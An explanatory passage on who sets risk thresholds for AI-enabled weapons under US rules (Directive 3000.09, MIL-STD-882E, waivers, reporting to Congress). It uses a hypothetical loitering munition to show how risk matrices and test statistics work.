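# Who should set risk thresholds for AI-enabled weapons, and how agencies coordinate monitoring

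## What is a risk threshold for an AI-enabled weapon?

A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a system may not proceed, or may proceed only with a higher official's approval. Armed forces now have to set such limits for AI-enabled weapons. These are weapons, or the software that directs them, in which a machine-learned component (one trained on data rather than programmed rule by rule) helps find, identify, select or engage targets. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, and the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Talks among more than 120 countries in Geneva in November 2026 ended without binding rules on autonomous weapons,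 so limits written specifically for such weapons still come mostly from the states that field them.

The American rules are the most public, and most of the vocabulary comes from two Department of Defense documents. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is its standard for managing safety hazards in all military equipment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the current administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive. No new text seems to have become public by the start of December 2026, so this section uses the 2023 definitions.

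### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes systems that a supervisor can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The distinction therefore depends largely on what the operator has to select, and the department is fairly strict about this. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not.

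The *example munition* is a hypothetical weapon, a small single-use aircraft with a camera and a warhead. A crew assigns it a search area and a time limit, then launches it. It flies a search pattern while its software classifies the vehicles the camera picks up. When one scores highly enough as an armoured vehicle, the munition dives and explodes. Nobody approves the particular vehicle. Although a person chose the place, the time and the kind of target, the munition is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, because "armoured vehicles" is a class and no operator picked out a specific group.

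This distinction is easy to blur. Suppose the crew launches several of these munitions at a tank column that a reconnaissance drone spotted 20 minutes earlier. This looks semi-autonomous. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan uses a similar case to ask whether the weapons may hunt for single tanks believed to have belonged to the column if it has scattered before they arrive. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original order, and he notes that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bound a target group must be.

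He also observes that the label depends partly on policy. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. The drone would change category if its users dropped that rule.

### Is targeting software a weapon?

It is harder to tell whether Directive 3000.09 covers software used only at a headquarters. Suppose a targeting program combines feeds from drones and satellites, proposes where enemy armour is, and assigns the example munition its search area. The munition plainly falls under the directive, but the program may not, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". An error in the program can still send a working munition to the wrong village.

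Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, want the Pentagon to close this gap. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, they argue that people still read the definition with a drone or a loitering munition in mind, while the decision about what to strike is moving into the software that commands it. Their examples include Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield management system that connects drones and other sensors to the units using them, and the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal acquisition program in March 2026. They would extend the term "autonomous weapon system" to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or in the software that commands one. The directive would then cover such software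 as well as the munition.

Tan sees no need to overhaul the existing categories. He would clarify the borderline cases and decide where to place "agentic" software, which is AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks for a commander. But he too expects that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon, which could strain definitions built around the weapon system.

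The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Bondar and Mande acknowledge that the current definition is based on function, so software that chose and struck targets without an operator would arguably already meet it. Software that only recommends targets is a harder case, and their wording does not help much with it. It keeps the test of "without further intervention", which a program that proposes a target and waits for an officer to approve it would still fail. They also want the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than the definition they offer. The label matters less for setting risk limits, because a wrong recommendation that a hurried officer approves can kill the same people as a wrong classification aboard the munition. The term "AI-enabled weapon" covers both.

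### Risk, and which harms it counts

The Pentagon's safety standard defines a *mishap* as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, and a *hazard* as a condition that could lead to one. *Severity* is the magnitude of the consequences, *probability* is the likelihood that the mishap will occur, and *risk* is the combination of the two. One hazard of the example munition is that its software confuses tracked excavators with armoured vehicles, and the mishap is a strike on an excavator. This mishap is in the top severity category, where the Department of Defense places any mishap that could kill someone. Its probability depends on both the software and the number of excavators at work in the search area.

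*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safety measures have taken effect, such as better training data, an abort command, or a rule against launching near towns. The 2012 standard has no entry for the term, though its predecessor had one. The nearest entry is *event risk*, the risk from a hazard in a specified configuration of hardware and software during a particular event, such as testing or fielding the system. Event risk is a useful concept for AI-enabled weapons because it ties each estimate to a specific version of the system and a specific event.

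Directive 3000.09 defines an *unintended engagement* as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

Unintended engagements and civilian harm overlap, but they are different categories. If the example munition hits a friendly armoured vehicle, the engagement is unintended but may harm no civilians. If it hits the intended tank and also kills a passer-by, and that harm is within what the commander foresaw and the law permits, a civilian has died without an unintended engagement. The safety standard did not define civilian harm until the Air Force's 2023 revision, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the revision also included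 requirements on civilian harm among its examples of what a program should identify and document. Two offices can give different figures for the "risk" of the same munition because one counts unintended engagements and the other counts dead civilians.

### Three uses of the word "threshold"

"Threshold" can mean a limit on risk, a performance figure used as a proxy for that limit, or a point at which the decision goes to someone more senior.

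The most direct kind of threshold is a limit on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For the example munition, such a limit might be one strike on a civilian vehicle per 10,000 launches (an invented figure, like the others given for it).

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cited the aviation rule when they distinguished risk thresholds from capability thresholds for the most advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. They defined a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, and a capability threshold by what a model can do, which is easier to evaluate but an imperfect proxy for harm. They considered risk thresholds more principled, but thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to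 be the sole basis for decisions. They therefore advised the companies that release these models to define a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

For a weapon, the stand-in for risk is usually a performance figure, such as a maximum rate of misidentification in trials. The advice of Koessler and colleagues still applies, except that higher capability now means less risk. They treat crossing a capability threshold as a warning because a general-purpose model becomes more dangerous as its capabilities grow, whereas a munition that gets better at telling tanks from excavators becomes safer, other things being equal. Its performance threshold is therefore a standard it must meet.

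How loosely such a figure can be tied to risk is a matter of simple arithmetic. Say that the example munition passes its trials if it mistakes no more than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for armour, and that it only just passes. Over open country it might inspect two civilian vehicles before it comes to a tank. The chance that it strikes one of them is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. Over a busy road it might inspect 50, and the chance is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The munition and its test score are the same in both places, and the risk differs by a factor of about twenty. (The sum assumes that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, for instance around one make of excavator.)

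Crossing a trigger, by contrast, need not stop anything. Koessler and colleagues describe limits that would oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might hold a veto. They also describe how an organisation can combine several limits, allowing low risks, attaching conditions to middling ones and refusing the highest. The Pentagon's safety standard sorts risks into High, Serious, Medium and Low, and the level determines how senior the person who accepts the risk must be. The Department of Defense defines *acceptable risk* as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". That definition sets no numerical limit, and a High rating does not by itself forbid anything.

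A trigger need not depend on an estimate of risk. Under Directive 3000.09, many autonomous weapons go to senior officials because of how they select targets, and the example munition would too, no matter how well it had performed in trials. The directive also makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It contains no figures, and the phrase could cover limits on risk, performance figures or both. Minimising failures under the directive means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This allows for some risk, because a weapon that never fired would avoid unintended engagements but could not meet those objectives.

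### When a threshold applies

A weapon's risk can be checked against a threshold at several points in its life, and the evidence is different each time. During development, the evidence is little more than a design, simulations and early trials, but changes are cheap. An official who finds the estimated risk of the example munition too high can still require a command that aborts the dive.

The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as distinct from testing, exercises or experiments. A weapon can count as fielded however it was bought, and even if it is a prototype. For example, an army that gives a unit 200 "experimental" munitions for use in combat has fielded them.

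In a given operation, a commander has to judge whether the conditions of the weapon's trials hold in that place and at that time. A munition that stayed within its risk limits over open country may far exceed them over a busy road. American combatant commanders have to use such weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and approval, which leaves a fair amount to judgement when conditions differ from those in testing.

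The last point is continued use, which is perhaps the easiest to neglect when a weapon has machine-learned components. The risk can change if the manufacturer retrains the software, the war moves to a region with different farm machinery, or the enemy starts to build decoys. The Pentagon requires monitoring for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing, and a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon has changed substantially. An incident is also evidence about the risk. Suppose the estimate was one wrong strike in 10,000 launches, and a munition hits an excavator within the first 20. If the estimate were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 500. The estimate is more likely to be wrong, and a threshold set in advance can require someone to suspend use while they check.

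At each of these points, somebody has to estimate the risk and somebody has to decide whether to accept it, and who should do each is a separate question. Test engineers can estimate how often the example munition will hit the wrong vehicle over a certain kind of road. Whether stopping a tank column is worth that risk also depends on how to weigh harm against military benefit, how much to spend on further safeguards and how much doubt to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues identify much the same trade-offs for commercial AI, and think regulators have the most legitimacy to define the limits there. They also warn that a fixed limit gives people an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. That incentive is presumably strongest where the people who estimate the risk work for the official who wants to accept it.

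## Who sets the thresholds today?

In the United States, a small group of senior Pentagon leaders decides whether an autonomous weapon may go into development and whether it may reach the troops. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), names the officials who must sign off and lists what they must check, but it leaves them to judge how much risk is acceptable.

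### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it falls into an exempt group. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous here, so the Army could not get the example munition out of review by adding a setting in which the crew picks each target. The exempt groups are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
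- operator-supervised weapons that protect a base, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment ("materiel") and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which would presumably include some jammers.

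The example munition fits none of these. It attacks vehicles, which are materiel, but it hunts them and defends nothing. (The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for Congress, describes senior review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons too. The directive exempts them unless they also have an autonomous mode.)

The exemptions are wider than they look. The one for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023, and Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that its scope depends heavily on the word "defending". A drone over enemy territory is always under threat, so almost any weapon it carries could count as defensive. In his example, a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon could fight a tank formation it happened to meet, without senior approval, provided it did not target humans,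 even though tanks usually have humans inside them.

The 2023 edition also extended the exemption for base defence to networked weapons located away from the base they protect. Breaking Defense read this as allowing such a weapon to keep firing if the network fails and nobody is on site to supervise it. That reading is debatable, because the exemption covers only weapons designed so that an operator can step in. The concern is still reasonable, because Patriot air-defence launchers fired in error in 2003.

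The service that wants a weapon decides first whether the weapon needs senior review. It must submit any weapon "for which approval is required", and the Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to make it document why an exempt weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. The service can ask a working group for advice on whether a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not require it to. If the service interprets "defending" broadly, the senior reviewers may never see the weapon.

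Early research is also exempt from senior review. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when it came out, said then that it did not cover science and technology work, meaning laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense reported that most advanced programs at the time were still at that stage, including the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ships. The first review comes before "formal development", which for a major program starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering work. For smaller programs it starts after the preliminary design review.

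### Who signs, and on what evidence

To develop the example munition, the Army would send a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who must approve it together with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. The Army would need a second approval before fielding the munition, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Any one of these officials can block the request by refusing to sign. The directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system" for a weapon that fails.

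Before development there is little to look at except a design and some plans. The three must verify that:

- the crew will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force;
- the munition will stay within its search area and time limit, and will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot;
- the design and the planned way of using it account for risks to "non-targets", which for this munition include excavators and their drivers;
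- the design reduces the probability and consequences of failures, including through protection against tampering and hacking;
- there are plans to test the munition under realistic conditions, with an enemy who fights back;
- there are plans to keep its AI consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding the munition, the Army must have tested how well it performs in realistic conditions, which for this weapon ought to include decoys. The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour that appears later. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. The Army must have monitoring in place to catch changes in the surroundings, the data or the way units use the weapon. Lawyers must have finished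 the full review.

Only the list for development includes an explicit check on risks to non-targets. At fielding, reviewers consider those risks through the test results and the requirement that crews can use the weapon in line with the law of war. This is slightly odd, because the best evidence on how often the munition misidentifies an excavator as a tank will become available between the two reviews.

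An approval covers the weapon as the reviewers saw it. The Army needs a new review before both development and fielding if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside the approval. The directive does not specify how large the difference must be. Commanders in the field also may not modify an exempt weapon, or use it in a way that takes it outside the exemption, without specific approval.

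The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the signatories but has no vote. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair, and its members represent the other under secretaries involved, the General Counsel, the chief AI officer, the director of operational testing, and several branches of the Joint Staff. All of them must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. The group helps the reviewers consider the department's various interests and advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and what problems might come up.

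This review process may do more to get weapons approved than to stop them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 edition had required a review without explaining how to start one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would give program managers "a green light", since they would know which criteria to satisfy. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, agreed about the effect but objected that "it's not a policy of self-restraint".

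### A standard without a number

None of the checks includes a numerical threshold. The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the vagueness is deliberate. The American government explained in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that no fixed level of judgement suits every context and that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. Noah Tan, in Just Security, traces the same position to an American statement at the United Nations in 2016.

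Human judgement in this sense can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not involve manual control. The crew of the example munition makes such decisions before launch, so the munition could meet the standard even though nobody approves the specific vehicle it destroys.

The requirement on failures is just as open. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as intended, and the standard of testing must fit the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon that could kill many bystanders therefore needs better evidence than one that could only damage a drone, but someone must still decide how much is sufficient. If the example munition mistakes 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for armour, the reviewers could approve it for open desert, approve it everywhere or reject it, and the directive gives no basis for calling any of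 those decisions wrong. The safety standard's risk matrix, which also applies to these weapons, does not resolve this either.

There is a good argument for leaving this open. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a loitering munition may have an hour to search, and a single rule about human involvement would probably be too strict for the gun or too lax for the munition. But without a defined standard, outsiders have nothing to compare a decision with. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic complained that neither edition of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is.

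The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees the setting of minimum thresholds, signs off on a weapon before development but not before fielding. Someone else signs off at that later stage, when there are test results to compare with the thresholds.

### Waivers and the public record

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the under secretaries involved, or the Vice Chairman, may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole. On paper, though, it covers only the review requirements, and the separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality remain.

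Very little is public about how often any of this has happened. In March 2019, more than six years after the first edition, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver.

The exemptions make the first explanation plausible. The American armed forces have used autonomous defences for decades, including the Aegis system on destroyers and the Phalanx gun, and the directive has exempted such defences since 2012. The weapons most likely to need review are offensive ones that choose their own targets, and the United States may not have brought one to formal development by 2019.

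After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon stopped discussing its reviews of particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that spokespeople repeatedly said they could not comment on them. One senior expert in the department said in August 2023 that "we have started that process" but that the details were classified, so at least one review was probably under way by then. No official count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers seems to have become public since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service could report only that senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

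Congress is entitled to know more than the public. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Secretary of Defense has had to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons. The act for 2025 added a yearly report, which DefenseScoop (2024) described shortly before the bill passed. The report must list which lethal autonomous weapons senior officials have approved, which have received waivers and which are still under review, with the dates of approvals and waivers. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the requirement runs until the end of 2029. The report may have a classified annex, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* in AGORA, a public database of AI laws.

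AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary to tell the committees about any waiver within 30 days of issuing it, including the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The section also added legal reviews to the yearly report. These rules make it harder to use the waiver quietly, but they only require disclosure, and the Pentagon can issue a waiver first and explain it up to 30 days later.

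### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

The White House's presidential memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive and requires the Secretary to review it every year after that. The department already had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, as Horowitz explained in 2023, although Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS describe the new schedule as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly review is still a large change for rules about a technology that moves this fast.

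The memorandum did not itself alter the signatories, the exemptions or the waiver. It told the Secretary to account for the evolving capabilities of AI, to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", and to keep the directive consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An update that tightened the evidence for fielding and one that shortened the review could both claim to follow it. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, but does not attach a number to that or to the other three qualities. (It also has rules for suppliers and joint tasks for agencies.)

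Three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of the update. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's current plans for autonomous weapons on 2 December without mentioning a revised directive. This is only weak evidence that no revision exists, because the memorandum does not order the Pentagon to publish the new text, and the Pentagon must report changes to the defence committees rather than the public. For anyone outside the government, the 2023 edition remains the best guide to the procedure.

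The memorandum's accountability clause holds "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable for meeting certain obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. It does not assign responsibility when a munition hits the wrong vehicle, although readers have taken the memorandum to settle who answers for military AI. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz welcomes its emphasis on a human chain of command, with commanders responsible for appropriate use. He sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy, and he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. The memorandum's opening does include a broader idea of accountability in its description of the armed forces, and this may shape the update. For now, responsibility for a weapon's errors rests on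 the directive and on ordinary military command.

The Pentagon is also creating new offices with a stake in who sets the thresholds. On 30 September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that the command should reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, and that the department plans to propose its first permanent commander to the president by 7 January. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects the office setting up the command to be a main influence on autonomous-systems policy and testing priorities for the next few years. That office's job includes trying out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee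 would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

Under all of these plans, as reported, the under secretaries and the Vice Chairman would keep their sign-off authority. But the reviewers depend on test results that others produce. If the organisation responsible for getting drones to troops quickly also decides what to test, it will have considerable influence over what the reviewers see.

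### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Targeting doctrine could matter more than senior review for headquarters software, which Directive 3000.09 may not cover. Joint targeting doctrine lays out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg News described it that June in a report carried by NDTV. The new version is not classified, but the public has access only to the outdated 2018 version.

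The doctrine has a new chapter on the future of targeting. It describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates each action, and predicts a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, whatever automated tools they use.

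Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the statement goes further than the written rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 edition of the directive never required a human in the loop, and the 2023 edition does not require one either. The Pentagon could therefore change the practice the official described without breaking the directive, provided any new weapon that needed senior review received it. The statement is also only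 about AI, and some automatic defences select and engage targets without using AI.

### Legal reviews, and the British approach

In a weapons legal review, lawyers assess whether a force can lawfully use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires every state that has joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, to conduct these reviews. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews. The military departments must review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify, including those exempt from senior review. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

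For the example munition, legal reviewers would ask whether a crew can direct it at a specific military target, or whether it is indiscriminate by nature. If its software could not tell tanks from tractors at all, it might well fail. If it passes, the law does not require the Army to prefer an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to one of 1 in 100, or specify how much money or delay the improvement is worth. Commanders must still take precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm in each attack. A favourable legal review therefore does not show that the risk is low, and the people who sign for the weapon still have to decide how much risk to accept.

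Britain ties the level of approval more closely to risk. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and requires more senior approval for systems with more serious assessed risks. Under the American procedure, the program that assigns the example munition its search area may never reach the Pentagon's top officials, however risky it is. Under the British approach, that program would also need an assessment, and someone more senior would have to approve it if the risks were serious enough.

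## How is a threshold turned into a number and tested?

The Pentagon also ties the level of approval to the level of risk, but in its general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rather than in Directive 3000.09. Engineers list a system's hazards, rate how bad each mishap could be and how likely it is, and look up the two ratings in a matrix to find the risk level.

The 2012 text, which the Air Force changed in 2023, was still the current edition in June 2026. DeLuca (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in it, and that the Air Force would publish a successor in stages if the responsible bodies approved. No successor seems to have appeared. The definitions and figures below come from the 2012 text.

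### From a hazard to a signature

The Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four categories of severity. A Catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A Critical one could leave a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A Marginal mishap could cost someone a day's work or cause at least $100,000 of damage, and anything smaller is Negligible. (Environmental damage has its own scale.)

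Probability has five levels, from Frequent to Improbable, and a sixth, Eliminated, for a hazard that no longer exists. The binding part of the standard describes the levels mostly in words. "Remote", for instance, means unlikely but possible in the life of an item. An appendix adds numerical limits as guidance, and a program must document whatever numbers it uses. With those limits, the matrix looks like this:

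| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 up to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

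A wrong strike by the example munition could kill an excavator driver, so only the Catastrophic column applies. The risk is High unless the probability is below 1 in 1,000. It stays at least Medium unless engineers remove the hazard, and training and warnings don't count as removing it.

The probability also needs a unit. The appendix mentions units such as missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service, and the choice can change the rating. Suppose the munition attacks the wrong vehicle in 1 launch out of 100 and inspects 20 vehicles per launch. The mishap is Probable and the risk High when measured per launch, but the rate per vehicle inspected is 1 in 2,000, which makes the mishap Remote and the risk Serious. The launch is the more natural unit for a single-use weapon, because commanders order launches.

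A separate acquisition instruction from November 2020, DoDI 5000.88, names the officials who may accept each level of risk. The service's acquisition executive (in the Army, an assistant secretary) accepts High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU) lists no replacement for the instruction up to April 2026, although the log omits some documents.

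Before an official accepts a High or Serious risk, a representative of the troops who will use the system, at the same level as that official, must agree. The official must accept the risk before the program exposes anyone to the hazard, and again if later evidence shows that the risk is higher. Risk acceptance does not replace senior review, so the example munition would need both.

### Grading software by its control

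It is hard to assign a probability to software. The Department of Defense concedes in the standard that determining how likely a single software function is to fail is "difficult at best", and it rules out relying on historical data. It therefore grades software by how much control it has over the hardware. The categories are, in simplified form:

1. *Autonomous*: the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can reliably catch an error in time.
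2. *Semi-autonomous*: the software controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in, or it displays a warning on which an operator must act at once.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant*: the software gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, and several independent safeguards exist.
4. *Influential*: the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting.
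5. *No safety impact*.

The first two names are misleading for readers used to Directive 3000.09. If the crew can abort the dive, the example munition is still autonomous under the directive, but its software could count as semi-autonomous under the safety standard.

The category and the severity together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. If it could contribute to a Catastrophic mishap, software in the first two categories needs an analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Software in the third category doesn't need the code analysis, and software in the fourth doesn't need the code or design analysis. An abort command would therefore not reduce the work on the munition's classifier. If the program skips some of the classifier's required work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The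 program manager then either pays for the missing work or seeks formal acceptance of a High risk.

This grading can also apply to the headquarters program that assigns the search area, even though Directive 3000.09 may not cover that program. The program supplies information for critical decisions, so it would fit the third category if officers had several independent ways to catch its mistakes. If they did not, it would probably fit a stricter one.

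The method works less well for machine learning. Engineers can often find out why conventional software fails by reading its code. A classifier's behaviour comes largely from its training data, so they can learn little from its code about whether it can tell excavators from tanks, and most of the evidence has to come from tests.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the Army flies the example munition 300 times with a dummy warhead, over ground with both tanks and civilian vehicles, and it never attacks anything it should not. The true rate of unintended engagements could still be above zero. If it is *p* per launch, the chance of 300 clean flights is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent and smaller when *p* is higher. The Army can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. After *n* clean trials the upper limit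 is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the Army eventually launches 2,000 of these munitions, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 20 unintended engagements. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials do not establish that. The exact upper limit on the rate after 300 clean flights is 0.994 per cent, which falls just within the Occasional category. The risk is High, so the acquisition executive has to decide whether to accept it.

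Getting to a lower level takes far more trials:

| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Risk level if the mishap can kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | High |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | Serious |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | Medium |

Showing that such a weapon meets a limit of one wrong strike in 10,000 launches would take fifteen times as many test flights as the fleet has munitions, even though the limit sounds reasonable.

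These figures also assume no unintended engagements during the test. With one, the Army would need about 470 flights instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1 per cent. A good munition can also fail a strict test by chance. It would need a true error rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of completing 3,000 flights without an error, although the test is only meant to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

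The standard also does not specify which number to use in the matrix. The Department of Defense describes frequency as the actual or expected number of mishaps divided by the exposure, and its guidance on these numbers does not mention a confidence level. A program manager who used the observed rate, 0 in 300, could call the mishap Improbable and accept a Medium risk without asking anyone more senior. With the 95 per cent limit, the same 300 flights give a High risk. A numerical threshold therefore needs both a rate and a confidence level, with the confidence level preferably set before the trials begin.

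### When the trials do not resemble use

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of future launches, which they rarely are. If 290 of the flights took place over desert and ten over farmland, only ten flights provide evidence about farmland, so the upper limit there is about 26 per cent.

An enemy can make the estimate more inaccurate than any change in surroundings can. Random errors occur at some rate, but an opponent who discovers that a certain arrangement of sheet metal and heaters attracts the munition can build a hundred of them and put some next to occupied houses. Trials that include no attempts to deceive the munition cannot be used to estimate how often this would work.

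Software updates are also a problem because, strictly speaking, the 300 flights are evidence only about the version that flew. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, even repeated training on the same inputs can produce different models. Engineers may have good reasons to think a new version is no worse than the old one, but they need some evidence, and monthly retraining leaves little time to collect it.

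Munitions in the fleet also share errors. A random defect in one mechanical fuse is little evidence about the next, but if the classifier confuses one make of excavator with a tank, every munition with the same software is likely to do so. Twenty unintended engagements might be spread over a year, so that commanders could stop after the second or third, or they might all happen in one afternoon when a unit launches its munitions near a road-building site. The average rate can be the same in both cases. For the same reason, testers learn much less from 300 flights past the same ten vehicles than from 300 flights past different ones.

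### What is wrong with risk matrices

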